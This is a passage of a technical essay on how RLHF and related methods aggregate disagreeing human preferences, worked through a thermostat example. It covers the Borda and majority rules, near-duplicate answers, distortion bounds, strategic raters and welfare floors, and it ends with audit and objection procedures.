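The equation in step 1 already appears in Zermelo's 1929 work on tournaments.

If the residents compare every pair of thermostat settings equally often, the fitted scores are about 1.24 for 17 degrees, 1.55 for 20 and 0 for 23.

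| Comparison | Residents who agree | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 17 over 20 | 60% | 42% |
| 17 over 23 | 60% | 78% |
| 20 over 23 | 100% | 82% |

The model predicts that 58% prefer 20 to 17, but 60% actually prefer 17. All three predictions are wrong, yet each setting's average win rate is right. In both columns, 17 wins 60% of its comparisons and 20 wins 70%. More data wouldn't help, because no set of three scores can reproduce these win rates. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with the same pattern of rankings, using colours, and calls the result counterintuitive.

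The last stage of RLHF can then magnify the gap. If the base model picked each setting equally often, training with β at 10 would make it pick 20 degrees about 95% of the time. The result also depends on the base model. If it picked 17 on 80% of evenings and the other two on 10% each, training with β at 1 would leave 17 at 83%. The Borda order would appear in the relative increases, since the probability of 20 would grow by 41% of its starting value and that of 17 by only 4%.

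*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that this may be one reason some chatbots feel like "the safe average". Under the Borda rule, a distinctive reply that some people love and others hate tends to lose to a bland one. This explanation is plausible, but developers also deliberately train chatbots to be cautious, and the theorem can't separate the two causes.

### What majority labels change

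Some developers collect several answers for each pair and keep only the majority's. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects do this and treat the minority's answers as noise. Dropping those answers changes the aggregation rule. Each win rate becomes 0% or 100%, so an option's average win rate depends only on how many head-to-head votes it wins. The Copeland rule ranks options by that number, and it puts 17 degrees first because 17 degrees beats both of the other options.

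Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) prove in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that an unrestricted model trained on majority labels always ranks a Condorcet winner first, if one exists, and never reverses a unanimous preference.

The drawback is that the labels no longer record the size of a majority. The residents' unanimous preference for 20 over 23 gets the same kind of label as their 60–40 split over 17 and 20. When the majority labels form a consistent ranking, no finite scores fit best, because widening every gap between scores always improves the fit. The size of the gaps then depends on when the developer stops training, or on a penalty for large scores. The policy learns from those gaps, so a technical setting determines how strongly it favours the majority's choice.

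### Near-duplicate answers

Even without majority labels, the winner depends on what is in the pool. For the thermostat, the formula for the Borda score gives

$$B(20)-B(17)=0.5\,w_{23}-0.1,$$

so 20 wins only if 23 makes up more than a fifth of the pool. With three settings it makes up a third. Now suppose the developer adds 17.1, 17.2 and 17.3 degrees, which the residents can't tell apart from 17. The share of 23 falls to a sixth and 17 wins, although nobody's preferences have changed. Three near-copies of 20 would also make 17 win, because 20 owes its lead to comparisons with 23, which would become rarer.

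Chatbot developers are especially likely to face this problem. A language model usually writes the candidate replies, and it may produce ten paraphrases of one answer but a single version of another, which affects how much each comparison counts. Something similar can happen on LM Arena, which ranks chatbots with a Bradley–Terry model. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) warns that this ranking is sensitive to which chatbots are paired, and that LM Arena deliberately shows new and highly ranked chatbots more often.

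Deleting exact copies is easy, but paraphrases are harder to handle. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025), Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang propose giving less weight to candidate responses that have many others close to them. Each candidate's weight is the probability that it is the nearest candidate to a point drawn at random from the space of possible responses. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of its two candidates' weights. Under this weighting, adding a near-copy barely changes the other candidates' scores, provided that large scores incur a small penalty and people's preferences change smoothly across the space of responses.

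Suppose the possible temperatures run from 15.5 to 24.5 degrees. Each of the three original settings is nearest to a third of that range. After the developer adds the near-copies of 17, the four settings around 17 share 35% of the weight, 20 has 32% and 23 still has 33%, so 20 still wins.

The method protects the result from copies, but the result still depends on the chosen range and on how closeness is measured. If the range started at 5 degrees instead, 23 would be nearest to only 15% of it, and 17 would win without any copies. For text, the developer has to decide which replies count as close. A measure based on shared words might treat "take this with alcohol" and "don't take this with alcohol" as near-duplicates.

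### When the model reverses a unanimous preference

An unrestricted reward model never scores an option below one that everybody likes less. A real reward model calculates scores from features of the text, so changing one score changes others. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that such a model can reverse a unanimous preference, even when people's preferences depend on the same features in the same simple way.

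A version of their construction works for a boiler with four modes. The reward model scores each mode by a weighted sum of its warmth and quietness.

| Mode | Warmth | Quietness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 |
| D | −0.01 | 0.005 |

Three residents give warmth a weight of 1 and quietness a weight of 3. The other two want a cool room and don't mind noise, so their weights are −1 and 0. All five prefer mode D to mode C, three because it is quieter and two because it is cooler. But if they compare every pair equally often, the best-fitting weights are about 0.19 for warmth and 0.13 for quietness. C then scores 0 and D scores about −0.001, so the model ranks C above D.

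The model has only two weights to fit six comparisons. Five of the comparisons involve A or B and are between options that differ a lot, so they largely determine the weights. C and D are so alike that any moderate weights give them nearly the same score, so getting their order right hardly improves the fit.

A bigger model won't necessarily prevent the failure. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) prove in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that it can still occur when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width and suitably bounded weights. They choose the options after fixing the model's size, so no size is safe for every set of options. The proofs don't show how often large models fail.

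This problem may rarely arise with many raters, because they seldom all agree. But Hollender and Kraiczy also apply it to training on a few written principles, treating each principle as a voter. If one reply is more helpful, more honest and less harmful than another but scores lower, the reward model is clearly wrong.

Majority labels don't solve this problem when the reward has to be a weighted sum of features. Ge and colleagues prove that no method for learning such a reward can guarantee that it preserves unanimous preferences if it uses only the winner of each head-to-head vote. Their remedy builds a ranking from the top. For each place, it tries the options in order of how many head-to-head votes they win, and accepts the first one that some weighted sum could put there without reversing a unanimous preference. This works if every rater's ranking fits a weighted sum of the features,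 which is hard to check.

Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, drop that assumption. They add a separate correction to each option's score and look for the smallest total correction that makes the scores respect every unanimous preference and as many majority preferences as cycles allow. In the worst case, this total grows with the square of the number of options. With 2,000 options and the margin they required between scores, the worst-case total for the basic version of their method is 10, but on real data the total was about 0.002.

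A practical drawback is that only replies in the training data have corrections. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore also add a penalty for every preference that the feature weights alone predict incorrectly, which makes the corrections slightly larger. They tested the weights alone on data from the Habermas Machine, a language model that helps groups find common ground. Five people had ranked four statements on each of 500 questions.

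| Preferences that the weights reversed | Bradley–Terry | Nasipuri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| Other majorities | 22.7% | 1.7% |

The improvement is large, and their method took about a quarter as much computing time as the other. But they measured both methods on the comparisons used for fitting. With 768 features and at most 3,000 comparisons, a method that optimizes directly for those comparisons should do well on them, and its lead could be smaller on new statements.

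Hollender and Kraiczy suggest changing the data instead. They prove that ordinary training respects unanimity in an idealised case where the comparisons cover every direction in the feature space equally and the two options always differ by the same amount. In the boiler example, this would mean comparing modes that trade warmth for quietness as often as modes where both improve together. Developers can equalise the size of the differences by changing the training formula, but covering the directions evenly may require new comparisons. Even with both changes, training can override majorities.

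### Training as a game between two policies

Some methods skip the scores and work directly with win rates. Their advantage is clearest when majority preferences form a cycle. In the three-person house with the rattling boiler, 17 beats 20, 20 beats 23 and 23 beats 17, each by two votes to one. A Bradley–Terry model gives all three settings the same score, so training on those scores wouldn't change the policy. A base model that picked 23 on 80% of evenings would still do so after training.

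A maximal lottery is based on a game in which two players each name a setting. The first player's payoff is the share of residents who prefer that player's setting minus the share who prefer the other player's.

| First player's setting | Rival names 17 | Rival names 20 | Rival names 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0 | 1/3 | −1/3 |
| 20 | −1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 23 | 1/3 | −1/3 | 0 |

A player who always names the same setting loses to a rival who knows it, so the first player should choose at random, with probabilities $p_{17}$, $p_{20}$ and $p_{23}$ that give an average payoff of at least zero against any rival. Against a rival who names 17, the average payoff is $(p_{23}-p_{20})/3$, so $p_{23} \ge p_{20}$. Similarly, a rival who names 20 requires $p_{17} \ge p_{23}$, and one who names 23 requires $p_{20} \ge p_{17}$. All three conditions hold only when the probabilities are equal, so the maximal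 lottery picks each setting with probability 1/3.

If the majorities differ in size, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. When one option beats all the others, as 17 does in the five-person house, the lottery always picks it, even if it wins each vote by only 51 to 49.

Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and others proposed, plays this game with whole policies. It looks for the policy $\pi$ that does best against its most dangerous rival $\pi'$:

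$$\max_\pi\,\min_{\pi'}\,P(\pi\succ\pi'),$$

where $P(\pi\succ\pi')$ is the chance that a random person prefers a reply from $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$. Developers can't list every possible reply, so they approximate the solution by training a policy against versions of itself. As in RLHF, a penalty keeps both policies close to the base model. Exact copies of a reply don't change a maximal lottery, but Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can, however close they are.

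It isn't clear how often real preferences form cycles. Xiao and colleagues cite a proof by Liu and others that, with just three raters, the chance of a cycle approaches certainty as the number of responses grows. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) describes this as a result about growing numbers of raters, but adding raters doesn't by itself make a cycle nearly certain. If everyone ranks three options at random, a very large group has a cycle only about 9% of the time. In a long list of responses, a cycle among the bad ones also doesn't affect which response should win.

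### How much utility a rule can lose

Win rates don't reveal how much people care, so any rule based on them can miss the option with the highest average utility. Distortion measures how bad the miss can be. Let U(x) be the average utility of option x, on a scale from 0 to 1, and U(f) the average utility of what rule f chooses after seeing unlimited comparisons. Then

$$\text{distortion}(f)=\sup_{\text{populations}}\;\frac{\max_x U(x)}{U(f)},$$

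where "sup" means the largest value the ratio can reach or approach. A distortion of 2 means that the rule always achieves at least half of the best possible average.

Gölz and colleagues calculate distortion for people who each follow a Bradley–Terry model with their own utilities. A person chooses x over y with probability $\sigma(s\,(u(x)-u(y)))$, where s is the sharpness of their choices. (Gölz and colleagues call it β, which is unrelated to the β in RLHF.) People choose almost at random when s is near zero. When s is large, they nearly always pick the option they prefer, so slight and strong preferences produce the same answers.

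They prove that if each person answers one question, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

$$D(s)=\frac{s}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}}.$$

In the proof, a small minority, a share q of the population, gives option A a utility of 1 and every other option 0. The majority gives A a utility of 0 and every other option a tiny utility ε. With the right q, every comparison splits 50–50, so no rule can distinguish A from the others, and when there are many options, any rule will almost certainly fail to select A. A 50–50 split requires $q(\sigma(s)-\tfrac12)$ to equal about $(1-q)\,s\varepsilon/4$. Option A's average utility is q and every other option's is (1 − q)ε, so the ratio of the first to the second is $s/(4\sigma(s)-2)$, which equals D(s).

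Nash learning reaches this limit exactly. On average, people choose its policy π's replies over those of any permitted policy at least half the time, including those of the policy π* with the highest average utility. For utilities between 0 and 1, the probability of choosing an option with utility u over one with utility v, minus 1/2, is at most $s\,(u/4-\ell v)$, where $\ell=(\sigma(s)-\tfrac12)/s$. Averaging over people and replies gives $0\le U(\pi)/4-\ell\,U(\pi^*)$, so U(π*) is at most 1/(4ℓ) times U(π), and 1/(4ℓ) equals D(s).

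For standard training without a penalty for leaving the base model, the worst case is higher than D(s) but no higher than its square.

| Sharpness s | Chance of choosing the worst option over the best | Nash learning | Upper limit for standard training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 12% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 4.6 | 1% | 2.34 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.0 | 25 |

With the penalty, Nash learning keeps its guarantee, measured against the best policy equally close to the base model, but the worst case for standard training gets exponentially worse as s grows. Suppose s is 10 and nearly everyone gives option A a utility of 0.1, B a utility of 0 and C a utility of 1, while one person in 4,000 likes only B. Raters compare A and B almost exclusively with C. Both nearly always lose, but the few people who like B raise its win rate slightly above A's, so B gets the higher score. If the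 base model hardly ever produces C and the penalty keeps C rare, training has to choose between A and B, and it picks B even though A's average utility is 400 times B's.

This failure depends on raters comparing options other than those the policy can produce. Developers often have raters compare replies from the base model itself, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the distortion can be in that case. If the two options in a pair are also not sampled independently of each other, the distortion of standard training has no upper limit.

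A worst-case bound doesn't show what usually happens. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person, then measured utility with ratings they had held back. Under Nash learning, the ratio for the worst-served group averaged 1.28. Their method, which can serve different coffees to different groups, lowered it to 1.08. The method matches the D(s) guarantee for every group on a list fixed in advance, even if the groups overlap, but it requires data on which groups each user belongs to. It also couldn't help with the thermostat, because everyone there gets the same temperature.

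Distortion also depends on the choice of scale. On the household's original utilities, 17 degrees has a total of 34 and 20 degrees has a total of 20, so choosing 20 degrees gives a ratio of 1.7. Adding 10 to every utility lowers that ratio to 1.2 without changing anybody's preferences. If each person's utilities are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, 20 degrees becomes the best choice, and choosing 17 degrees gives a ratio of 1.07. A low distortion therefore means little unless people's utilities are comparable, and even then it doesn't show who bears the loss.

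### Why standard training may still work

If standard training can override majorities and lose so much utility, we need to explain why it succeeds. Xiao and colleagues point out that developers usually pay only one person to label each pair, because a second label would double the cost. Every recorded win rate is then 0% or 100%, as it would be if each pair were labeled with the majority's choice. They prove that if every pair of replies to a prompt has exactly one label, an unrestricted model gives the highest score to any reply that wins all its comparisons.

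This defence is weaker than it sounds, because the winner is the Condorcet winner of the labels, and the labels may not represent the population. Suppose the assistant draws a new resident at random to compare each pair of temperatures. Then 20 has a 40% chance of winning both of its comparisons, and 17 has a 36% chance. In the remaining 24% of cases, the three labels form a cycle and all the scores are equal. So 17 is less likely to win than 20, even though most residents prefer it. If one resident labels all three pairs, the model learns that resident's ranking.

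A reward model also learns from many prompts at once. If thousands of prompts raise the same dispute and a different person labels each one, a network that treats those prompts alike will learn something close to the 60–40 split. The win rates are then no longer 0% or 100%, and training can again apply the Borda rule. Xiao and colleagues call the good behaviour largely incidental and recommend majority labels for developers who collect several answers per pair.

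There are simpler reasons why standard training succeeds. When raters mostly agree, as they do about whether a program runs, every sensible rule picks the same reply. If a prompt has only two candidate replies, the Borda winner and the majority winner are the same. The rules differ when a prompt has three or more serious candidates and people persistently disagree about them.

### An audit

A developer can look for such prompts before deciding whether the choice of rule matters.

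1. Reconstruct the win rates. Most datasets have one label per pair, so the developer has to choose a sample of prompts and ask many people about every pair of replies. Five people aren't enough: with a true split of 60–40, the less popular reply wins a vote of five 32% of the time, and a vote of 25 still goes the wrong way 15% of the time.

2. Record the pool. The developer needs to know how often each reply appeared in the training comparisons, and which replies are paraphrases of one another.

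3. Compute the winner under each rule. For the thermostat, the results are:

| Rule | Winner |
|---|---|
| Borda score, with each setting a third of the pool | 20 |
| Borda score, with 23 a sixth of the pool | 17 |
| Majority labels (Copeland) | 17 |
| Maximal lottery | 17 |

4. Compare these winners with the trained system. The reward model's favourite may match none of them, because its features limit the scores it can give. The developer should count the unanimous preferences that it reverses. For the policy, the useful figure is each reply's probability after training divided by its probability before, since a reply may be common only because the base model already favoured it.

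5. List the prompts where the winners differ. To remove differences due to chance, the developer can repeat the calculation on many random resamples of the raters and keep the prompts where the winners still differ in at least nine resamples out of ten.

The list of prompts on which the rules disagree is more useful than their overall percentage because it shows what the choice of rule affects. If most of the disagreements are about tone or length, the developer can reasonably keep the existing procedure. If they involve medical advice or contested political questions, someone should choose the rule deliberately, and the people it affects should be able to find out which rule was chosen.

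## Testing for manipulation and for harm to minorities

An audit of which option wins assumes that people answer truthfully, but people who know how the system combines their answers may have a reason not to. An option that wins under every rule can also leave somebody badly off, so designers need to test for that too.

### Lying to the thermostat

With honest rankings, the Borda rule gives 20 degrees 7 points, 17 degrees 6 and 23 degrees 2. If two of the three residents who want 17 move 20 to the bottom of their rankings, 20 drops to 5 points and 17 wins with 6. Adding utilities can also be manipulated. If the two residents who want 20 report utilities of 0, 10 and 5 for 17, 20 and 23 degrees instead of 2, 4 and 3, the total for 20 rises to 32 and the total for 17 falls to 30.

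| Rule | Honest result | Fewest liars needed | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda points | 20 | Two | Two who want 17 rank 20 last |
| Sum of utilities, from 0 to 10 | 17 | Two | The two who want 20 report 0, 10 and 5 |
| Maximin | 20 | One | One who wants 17 reports 1 for 20 degrees |
| Product of utilities, from zero | 17 | One | One who wants 20 reports 0 for 17 degrees |
| Majority votes | 17 | Impossible in this house | – |

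The victims can retaliate, which sometimes leaves everyone worse off. If all three residents who want 17 rank 20 last under the Borda rule, the other two can respond by ranking 23 first. Then 23 wins with 7 points, against 6 for 17 and 2 for 20. The two who retaliated prefer 23 to 17, but all five residents prefer 20 to 23.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

A better voting rule cannot entirely prevent manipulation. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved a theorem about rules that pick a single winner from people's rankings. Suppose such a rule accepts every possible combination of rankings, and at least three options can win. If the rule is strategyproof, meaning that nobody can ever gain by misreporting their ranking, then it has a dictator, whose favourite among those options always wins.

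The proof is short for two residents, Ann and Ben, who rank three settings without ties. Once Ann has reported her ranking, Ben's menu consists of the settings he can bring about by varying his own report.

1. The rule must always give Ben his favourite from his menu, or he would gain by lying. The same goes for Ann and her menu.
2. Ann's favourite is always on Ben's menu. Some pair of reports makes it win, so if Ben gives his report from that pair, Ann can get her favourite, and by step 1 her honest report does get it. It follows that a setting wins whenever both rank it first.
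3. Ben's menu depends only on Ann's favourite. Suppose two of her possible rankings both put 17 first, but only one of them lets Ben have 23. If Ben ranks 23 first and 17 second, he gets 23 in one case and 17 in the other, so Ann would sometimes gain by reporting the wrong ranking.
4. The menu can't contain exactly two settings. Suppose Ann's favourite is 17 and Ben can get 17 or 20 but not 23. Let Ann rank them 17, 23, 20 and Ben 23, 20, 17. Ben gets 20, which Ann likes least. By claiming that 23 was her favourite, she would get 23 instead.
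5. The menu therefore holds either Ann's favourite alone or all three settings, and it must be the same whatever her favourite is. Otherwise, Ann could claim a favourite that leaves Ben no choice and so stop him from picking the setting she likes least. If the menu always holds one setting, Ann is the dictator. If it always holds three, Ben is.

The theorem does not cover every case. With only two options, majority voting is strategyproof. Designers can also limit the rule to preferences with a structure that makes strategyproof voting possible, or use a rule that involves chance.

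### Medians and random draws

Suppose the assistant asks each resident for an ideal temperature and sets the heating to the median, which is 17 degrees. If it used the mean, 18.2 degrees, one resident who wants 20 could raise it to 20 by claiming to want 29. The same claim would leave the median at 17. A person whose ideal is above the median can move it only by reporting a number below it, which can only take the temperature further from that ideal. Nobody can gain by misreporting if everyone's preferences are single-peaked, as they are in this house.

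The median isn't the only strategyproof rule. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) notes that always choosing the lowest report, the second highest or any other fixed position is strategyproof. *Peak-Robust Voting Rules* (2026) states Hervé Moulin's general result from 1980. When preferences are single-peaked, the strategyproof rules that treat everyone alike and never pick an option that everyone likes less than another are exactly those that add n − 1 fixed reports to the n real ones and take the median. A household that worries more about cold than heat could therefore use the second-highest report, which is 20 in this house, and get a different temperature from the median without encouraging anyone to lie.

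The median's protection against manipulation disappears when preferences aren't single-peaked. In the house with the rattling boiler, the three residents' favourites are 17, 20 and 23, so the median is 20. But the resident who wants 23 likes 20 least because of the noise. If this resident reports 17 instead, the median becomes 17, which they prefer to 20.

That lie is risky for someone who doesn't know the other reports. In *Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules*, Yoshimura (2026) asks how many other people's reports a voter must know before a lie can help and can't backfire. For any rule that uses only people's favourites and meets three mild conditions, the answer is at most half the number of voters, rounded up. The median reaches this limit when the number of voters is odd, so a resident of the five-person house would need to know three other reports. A rule can fall far below the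 limit even if it offers few opportunities to cheat. Suppose the heating stays at 23 unless everyone names the same other setting. A resident who wants 17 and learns that one housemate will name 20 can safely name 20 too, because 17 is already impossible.

Random dictatorship, in which a randomly drawn person's choice decides, is strategyproof whatever people's preferences are. A person's report matters only if they are drawn, and then reporting truthfully gets them their favourite. However, the rule can never select a good compromise that is nobody's favourite. Suppose five people each rate a different film 10, rate one another's favourites 0, and all rate a sixth film 9. A random draw gives a total of 10, while the sixth film would give 45. The loss is smaller in the thermostat example, where the draw gives an average total of 0.6 × 34 + 0.4 × 20 = 28.4, compared with 34 if the assistant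 always chose 17.

Random dictatorship also limits what a coordinated group can gain, because lying can't raise the chance of the group's favourite above the group's share of the population. Kim and colleagues prove a looser limit of this kind for their proportional method. The lie that worked under the Borda rule backfires under their method. If two residents falsely rank 20 last, the probability of 17 falls from 60% to 43%, because the lie makes 23 look more popular.

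### Strategic raters

People who rate chatbot replies can use similar tricks. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* points out that raters start to rate strategically once they understand the aggregation rule, and standard training often applies the Borda rule. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study raters who want to influence the finished policy. They assume each rater's utility is a weighted sum of known features of a reply.

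Suppose one rater cares only about detail and another only about humour. Reply A scores 0.5 on both, while reply B scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on humour. A has the higher total utility, 1 against 0.75. But if the first rater pretends to dislike humour as much as they like detail, A's apparent total falls to 0.5 while B's stays at 0.75, so B is chosen. The first rater's real utility rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the second rater's falls from 0.5 to 0. A similar lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, which trains for the worst-off group. For another method, which maximises total utility, Kleine Buening and colleagues construct a case in which one liar among any number of raters eliminates nearly all the utility that the best policy would provide.

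They also prove that with k raters, any method that fully protects against manipulation (a strategyproof method) can end up with as little as 1/k of the best achievable total utility, even with unlimited data. Their proof turns a training problem into an election, so that a strategyproof training method would give a strategyproof voting rule. Such a rule must rely on dictators or on a fixed pair of options, even if it uses chance. In a case like the film example, it misses the compromise.

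Their own method accepts a small incentive to lie in return for better results. It fits a separate Bradley–Terry model to each rater's comparisons and works out the range of weights that each rater could plausibly have. For every combination of plausible weights, it takes the median across raters, one feature at a time. It then picks the policy that does best under the least favourable of these medians. Leaving out logarithmic terms, the most that rater i can gain by lying is proportional to

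$$\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}},$$

where d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons per rater, and $\kappa_i$ is lower when the rater's comparisons cover everything a policy might do. Four times as many answers halve this limit. If people report honestly, the policy falls short of the best average utility by at most an amount of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}}+\kappa\,k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}},$$

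where κ measures how well the comparisons cover the best policy. More raters shrink the first term but enlarge the second. When the number of raters doubles, each of them has to answer four times as many questions to keep the second term the same. That is a lot to ask when PRISM's users had about six conversations each.

The guarantees also require that a policy can raise or lower each feature independently. A thermostat can't do this, because more warmth means a higher bill. The proof of the second guarantee assumes that the raters' median weight approaches their average as more people join, which is true if weights are spread symmetrically. But if 60% of people slightly dislike a feature and 40% badly want it, the median still reflects the majority's slight dislike, however many people take part. The method therefore reduces the incentive to lie but doesn't protect a minority that has much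 more at stake.

### One vector for a model's effect on everyone

To protect such a minority, designers need to know what a model does to each person. Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to calculate this for a system that chooses between two options at a time. Each decision z has a list of numbers, $\alpha_z$, that records how the first option differs from the second on every feature. Person n has a list of weights, $\theta_n$, so the first option is better for them by $\alpha_z\cdot\theta_n$, the sum of each difference times its weight. If a model with weights θ picks the first option with probability $P_\theta(z)$, its impact is

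$$\psi(\theta)=\text{average over decisions of }\;\alpha_z\left(P_\theta(z)-\tfrac12\right).$$

The impact $\psi(\theta)$ is the average amount of each feature that the model delivers beyond what a coin toss would. Person $n$'s welfare, measured from the same baseline, is $\theta_n\cdot\psi(\theta)$.

Suppose Ann again gives comfort a weight of 0.7 and saving 0.3, and Ben has the opposite weights. Compared with 17 degrees, 20 degrees scores 5 higher on comfort and 4 lower on saving. A model that picks 20 on 90% of evenings has an impact of 0.4 × (5, −4), or +2 on comfort and −1.6 on saving. Ann's welfare is 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 1.6 = 0.92 and Ben's is 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 1.6 = −0.52. We could use the same impacts on comfort and saving to calculate the welfare of a thousand other residents if we knew their weights.

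The main theorem describes which impacts are possible. Each decision can lean any distance towards one option or the other, and averaging these leans across decisions gives an impact. The resulting impacts form a convex shape with flat sides, so any mixture of two possible impacts is also possible. Every impact inside the shape corresponds to essentially one set of model weights, and models that decide almost without randomness can get as close as desired to the boundary. Designers can therefore choose the impact they want first and then calculate a model that produces it.

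The theorem also shows that one model can reproduce the average effects of a random dictatorship without choosing a person at random. Standard training on pooled comparisons comes close to this when raters are decisive and the training decisions match the decisions the model faces in use. When raters are less consistent, they can gain influence by exaggerating. Someone who honestly picks their preferred option 73% of the time more than doubles their influence by picking it every time.

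### Limits on harm

Because welfare is linear in the impact, a rule such as "Ben's welfare must be at least −0.26" cuts a flat slice off the convex shape. Finding the highest total on what remains is a linear programme, which computers solve routinely. Without a limit, choosing 20 every evening gives the highest total for Ann and Ben, with 1.15 for Ann and −0.65 for Ben. With the limit, the model picks 20 on only 70% of evenings, so Ann gets 0.46 and Ben −0.26. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that such a limit always has the same effect as giving extra weight to the people it protects. Here, Ben's utilities would count about 1.8 times as much as Ann's.

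This trade involves a large loss because there is only one decision, and Ann and Ben disagree about it. With many decisions, the model can choose Ben's preferred option on those that matter a lot to him and little to Ann.

Suppose everyone in the five-person house must get a utility of at least 3 every evening. That rules out 17, which gives two residents 2, and 23, which gives three residents 0. Only 20 is left, and total utility falls from 34 to 20. If the minimum applies to each person's average instead, the assistant can alternate between 17 and 20. The two residents who want 20 then average exactly 3, the other three average 7, and total utility averages 27.

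A floor of 3 also requires people's utilities to be on comparable scales. A safer floor is that nobody should do worse than under a coin toss. Changing the unit of a person's utilities doesn't affect whether they meet this floor, and a solution always exists because the coin toss qualifies. Another option is to let nobody lose more than, say, 5% of the most they could have gained. With either floor, the total that the model maximises still depends on how designers compare people.

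Floors also give people a new reason to lie. Any resident could veto a setting by reporting a utility below 3 for it. For serious harms, designers should therefore look for evidence besides the resident's reported utility, such as a doctor's advice.

### Results on four datasets

Wojtowicz and colleagues applied the method to real choices about who should get a kidney, which charities should get surplus food, which chatbot reply is better, and whom a self-driving car should save. They fitted a set of weights to each person and calculated how much total welfare a random dictatorship would lose compared with the best possible model. To test the assumption of linear utilities, they also fitted a version with a squared term for each feature and compared how well the two versions predicted choices they had left out of the fitting.

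| Decisions | Loss from random dictatorship | Accuracy, linear | Accuracy with squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 87.8% | 89.1% |
| Chatbot replies | 26.0% | 74.5% | 77.3% |
| Food distribution | 31.0% | 79.5% | 77.6% |
| Trolley problems | 41.8% | 60.1% | 58.6% |

The loss was smallest where people agreed most. In the kidney and food data, most disagreements were about how much a feature mattered, not whether it was good or bad. For chatbot replies, standard training, random dictatorship and the model with the highest total welfare each left some of the 2,387 raters worse off than a coin toss would have. Setting a floor removed the worst losses but lowered average welfare, mainly because a few people's floors were hard to meet.

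Linearity means that each extra unit of a feature is worth the same. For kidneys, the tenth year of life gained would count as much as the first. This assumption fails for the thermostat if temperature is the only feature, since two residents prefer 20 to both 17 and 23. Adding the square of the temperature as a second feature solves the problem, and the theorem still applies. On the kidney data, where the squared terms clearly improved predictions, ignoring them reduced total welfare by only 1.1%. On the other datasets, the loss was at most 4%.

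Those results support the method for kidneys, where each person answered about 480 questions, but are less convincing for trolley problems. The squared version did worse there partly because 69 answers per person are too few to fit so many weights, so its failure doesn't show that people's utilities are linear. The linear version was also badly overconfident, with an average log loss (a measure that penalises confident mistakes) of 1.005, worse than the 0.69 from always predicting 50%. When the model of a person's preferences is that poor, its estimate of the harm to them means little.

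### Checks before release

Designers can start testing for manipulation by changing one person's collected answers, then two people's, and so on, and recording the smallest group that can gain by lying and how much everyone else would lose. If one rater can change the result, as in the thermostat example under maximin, designers need a different rule or a way to verify extreme answers.

They should then estimate utility for each person, and report the lowest values as well as the average. Group averages can hide low values. If one resident who wants 17 degrees and one who wants 20 share the top floor, their average utility at 17 degrees is 6, although the second resident's is only 2. Random samples can also miss small groups. If a system harms one user in a hundred, a random sample of 100 users has a 37% chance of including none of them, and even a sample of 300 has a 5% chance. Designers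 should recruit people who are likely to be at risk, and recheck the results for the worst-served users with new answers.

The result may also depend on weights that nobody can justify precisely, so it is useful to find the smallest change in weights that alters the decision. In the household example, 17 no longer has the highest total once the weight for the two residents who want 20 rises above 4.5. A household that thinks a weight of 2 is plausible and 5 is absurd can be fairly confident in choosing 17.

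Another test is to remove raters and see whether the result changes. If one resident who wants 20 moves out, the Borda winner changes from 20 to 17, while the sum still selects 17 whichever resident leaves. Ghafouri and colleagues found that leaving out inconsistent raters changed many majority verdicts on harmful prompts, so the choice of whom to remove matters too. Wojtowicz and colleagues calculate how each person's participation affects everybody else's welfare. But when they estimated these effects twice, from separate halves of each person's answers, the two sets of estimates correlated at 0.90 for kidneys and only 0.39 for chatbot replies and 0.08 for trolley problems. With so little data per person, designers should remove whole groups of raters instead of trusting the figure for any one of them. Even a large loss of welfare for others isn't a reason to exclude someone, since protecting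 a person with unusual needs can cause such a loss.

### Objections and asking again

Some harms will appear only after release. People therefore need a way to object that doesn't depend on winning a vote, because a minority would keep losing. The person objecting should be able to see what the system assumes about their preferences and which rule and weights it used. Someone with the authority to change the decision should review the case. If the claim is of serious harm, it makes sense to use a temporary safe setting during the review and to require evidence only for a lasting change. People who don't use the system should also be able to object, such as a tenant harmed by a chatbot's advice to a landlord.

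Complaints alone give a distorted picture, since many people never complain. Designers should also survey a random sample of users again at fixed intervals, repeating some questions from the first round. The right interval depends on how quickly preferences change. If 5% of people change their minds each month and don't change back, about 26% of the answers will be out of date after six months. Some events should trigger new questions immediately. For the thermostat, these include a resident moving in, an illness and a sharp rise in the price of gas.
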